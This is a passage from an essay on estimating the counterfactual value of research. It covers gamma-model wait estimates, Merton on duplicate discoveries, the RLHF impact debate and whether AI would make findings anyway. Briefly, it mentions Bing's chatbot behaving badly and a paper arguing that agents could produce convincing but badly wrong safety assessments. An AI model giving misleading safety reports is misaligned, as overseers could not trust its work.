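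In practice nobody knows the rate, so a researcher has to estimate it from a few cases. One way is to describe the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a shape $s$ and a rate $r$ measured in years. Each rival discovery adds 1 to $s$, and each year of watching for rivals adds 1 to $r$. The chance that nobody has made the next discovery after $w$ years is then

$$P(w) = \left(\frac{r}{r+w}\right)^{s}.$$

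Suppose the researcher starts with $s = 1$ and $r = 10$. The chance is $10/(10+w)$, which falls to one half after 10 years. The researcher then sees one project that a rival matched after six months, so $s = 2$ and $r = 10.5$. The median wait falls to

$$10.5\,(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 4.3 \text{ years}.$$

The table adds some other cases.

| What the researcher has seen | $s$ | $r$ | Median wait | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
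|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10 | 10 years | 33% |
| One project, matched after 19 days | 2 | 10.05 | 4.2 years | 11% |
| One project, matched after six months | 2 | 10.5 | 4.3 years | 12% |
| Ten projects watched for six months each, one matched at the end | 2 | 15 | 6.2 years | 18% |
| Ten projects watched for six months each, none matched | 1 | 15 | 15 years | 43% |

A gap of 19 days is hardly more informative than one of six months, because nearly all of the evidence is in the fact that a rival made the same finding at all. Even after a match, the next project could still have a large counterfactual value, because $V$ depends on the average delay. A small chance of very long waits raises that average to 10.5 years, more than twice the median.

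The starting values are invented, and one observation can't outweigh them. Someone who began with $r = 40$ would estimate a median wait of almost 17 years after seeing the same match.

### Why a pair can mislead

The update is valid only if the researcher would have counted the project even if nobody had matched it. A pair found by searching for parallel discoveries, like those on the old lists of multiples, provides almost no evidence about the rate, so the median should stay close to 10 years. The rows with ten projects avoid this problem if the researcher chose the projects before knowing which ones had rivals.

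The opposite error is to overlook that rivals drop a project once they see the answer. If a result has been public for ten years and nobody has rediscovered it, that doesn't add ten years to $r$, because hardly anyone was still trying. Only the time before publication counts. Including the later years makes lone discoveries seem harder to replace than they were.

Both 2023 teams knew *Toy Models of Superposition*, so their near-tie suggests that the next step was close once that paper existed. It does not suggest that anyone else was about to write *Toy Models*, which may have had the larger counterfactual value. When two findings build on the same earlier paper, the rate of discovery is also unlikely to stay constant. It probably jumps when the earlier paper appears and falls as people lose interest.

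New tools can raise the rate of discovery for everyone. Edward Lorenz noticed chaos in a computer simulation of the weather in 1961, when few scientists had computers. Within ten or twenty years many more were running simulations, and one of them would probably have noticed it if Lorenz hadn't.

Finally, two papers with the same main result may differ in quality. Each of the 2023 autoencoder papers contained evidence that the other lacked, so the loss of either would have been greater than their dates alone suggest, and $Q$ should include that extra loss. A finding's value also depends on whether it is published. Preamble reported prompt injection only to OpenAI, so other developers couldn't begin to defend their products until September 2022.

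### What duplicates are good for

So far this section has treated a second discovery only as a reason to value the first one less. Merton defended duplicates in 1963, when governments were spending much more on science and officials worried about "wasteful duplication". He accepted that duplication could be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone competent will solve, but argued that leaving a basic problem to one group might mean that nobody solves it.

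Suppose each group has a 40% chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.6^n$ for $n$ groups:

| Groups | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain from the last group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points |
| 5 | 92% | 5 points |

Merton thought there was an optimum amount of redundancy, beyond which another group adds too little to be worthwhile, though he admitted that he had barely formulated the problem. With three groups in this example, there is a 35% chance that two or more succeed. Nobody could have known beforehand which group to cut, even if the extra successes look like waste afterwards.

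He also pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed, so a second announcement gives it another chance. For example, Yun's group applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, but the frontier labs scaled up the method only after the two papers of 2023.

Duplicate findings can also confirm a result, although Merton noted that scientists sometimes make the same mistake independently. Confirmation is stronger when the groups use different methods, as in the three studies of the reversal curse. The two sparse-autoencoder teams both used automated scores, so their agreement is weaker confirmation.

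A duplicate of a lab's result by outside researchers is also useful if its models and code are public, as Cunningham and colleagues' were, because anyone can then check and extend the work.

Most of these benefits can also come from replicating a result after seeing it. Nanda's replications of Anthropic's work on autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, for example, both began after he had seen the results. Replication can target the results that matter most, and it usually takes less work than solving the problem from the beginning. The case for parallel work is strongest when nobody yet knows whether a problem has a solution.

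### When small accelerations add up

A gap of 19 days may matter more if later results depend on the first. Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, and each depends on the one before. If the first comes 19 days early, so do the next 20. Across all 21, people gain 399 days of use, which is worth about as much as having a single result more than a year sooner.

This works only if each step can happen as soon as the one before it is done. If the third discovery also needs a computer that nobody will build until a fixed date, the 19 days are lost at that step, and an early result helps only with the second discovery.

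Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how much a finding's worth can depend on whether others were about to make it. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built with it. Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023) defended the work against critics who said it had hastened dangerous AI.

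Christiano thought that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later, especially once it became commercially important. Developing it early let alignment researchers see where it failed and start sooner on better methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But he thought the most compelling case against his own impact was that most of these follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He had expected the methods to become interesting at a model size that turned out to be about 100 times too small.

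If RLHF was inevitable, developing it early did less harm as well as less good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that people had defended RLHF work as counterfactually important for safety while playing down its effect on AI progress. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that much of that investment would have come anyway as people learned what language models could do, so it made more sense to ask how much sooner it came because of ChatGPT.

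Once they did, they were much closer. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16. They still disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF, because nobody had a clean comparison. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently reached the public without RLHF and behaved badly. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

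Christiano also complained that if people credited every cause of the AI boom as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT, the causes would explain far more than 100% of it. If ChatGPT needed a strong model, good training and an easy interface, removing any one of them would have removed most of its effect, so each would get credit for most of it. The two autoencoder papers have the opposite problem. Either could replace the other, so counting only what would be lost without each one gives them too little credit in total.

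### When AI would have made the discovery anyway

Since 2025, safety researchers have had to consider that an AI might make the same finding. *You should delay engineering-heavy research*, a forum post from early 2025, compares the problem to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025. The post suggests that researchers assume a project's coding time halves every year, then explain why the project needs doing now when it would take a quarter as long to code in two years.

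The author reviewed their own papers from 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One tested attacks and defences on models that were already out of date. The author didn't consider ordinary rivals in this judgement, but mentions that another group independently did much of the work in one of the papers and published a week later.

The number of other people working on a discovery matters less if AI will soon make it. Suppose AI is certain to make it within three years. Under the gamma model, the average delay that a researcher avoids by making the discovery now falls only from 2.6 years to 2.3 after a match is seen. Without the three-year limit, a match cut the median wait by more than half.

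*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, applies similar reasoning to AI strategy. It recommends concentrating on decisions that people face before AI greatly expands their capacity for research, and leaving most other questions until then. A commenter replied that the prospect of later AI research should lower the value placed on working on a question now, but shouldn't rule the question out. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise adds nothing, work on it today loses about half its value. At 90%, it loses about nine-tenths. The best project in one area is often more than twice as good as the best in another, so halving the value of one may not change which to choose.

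One of the essay's authors answered that people should plan specifically for a future in which the AI help doesn't arrive, because it would probably look quite different from an average future, and work done now might be more or less useful in it. They also disagreed about how high the probability of AI help could go. The commenter thought it would seldom exceed 90%, partly because AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy.

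The discount also has to apply evenly across research areas. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* responds to people who dismiss research on preventing vast future suffering because aligned AI could do it later. The same reasoning would devalue much alignment research, since several labs plan to delegate that to AI too. The post also gives reasons for people to do some of the work themselves: they need practice to recognise good work and to produce examples for training AI, and they may learn that a problem is so hard that nobody should build the system in question.

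The value of human work then depends on how AI builds on it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. If AI's contribution adds to people's, one unit of human progress followed by 100 from AI makes 101, and the human share hardly matters. If AI multiplies what people understand, doubling their understanding beforehand doubles the result. One reader of the post suggested that the main product of today's safety research might be better researchers.

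*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a related case for starting long projects that AI can finish. A commenter adds that this works only if the people running the labs, or the agents themselves, choose to continue the work. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* also predicts that the labs will direct most of the AI labour when AI can first automate alignment research. The argument that AI would have found a result anyway is therefore least convincing for questions that labs neglect. Glitch tokens are the best example of such a question among the results that outsiders reached first.

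The argument that AI would soon have made a finding anyway is most convincing where success is easy to measure. In Anthropic's study of agents that reduced bad behaviour in small models, the agents had automatic scores to guide them. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard for people to supervise, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. If so, an AI that reached an answer sooner would not have replaced the human researchers, because someone would still have to check the answer.
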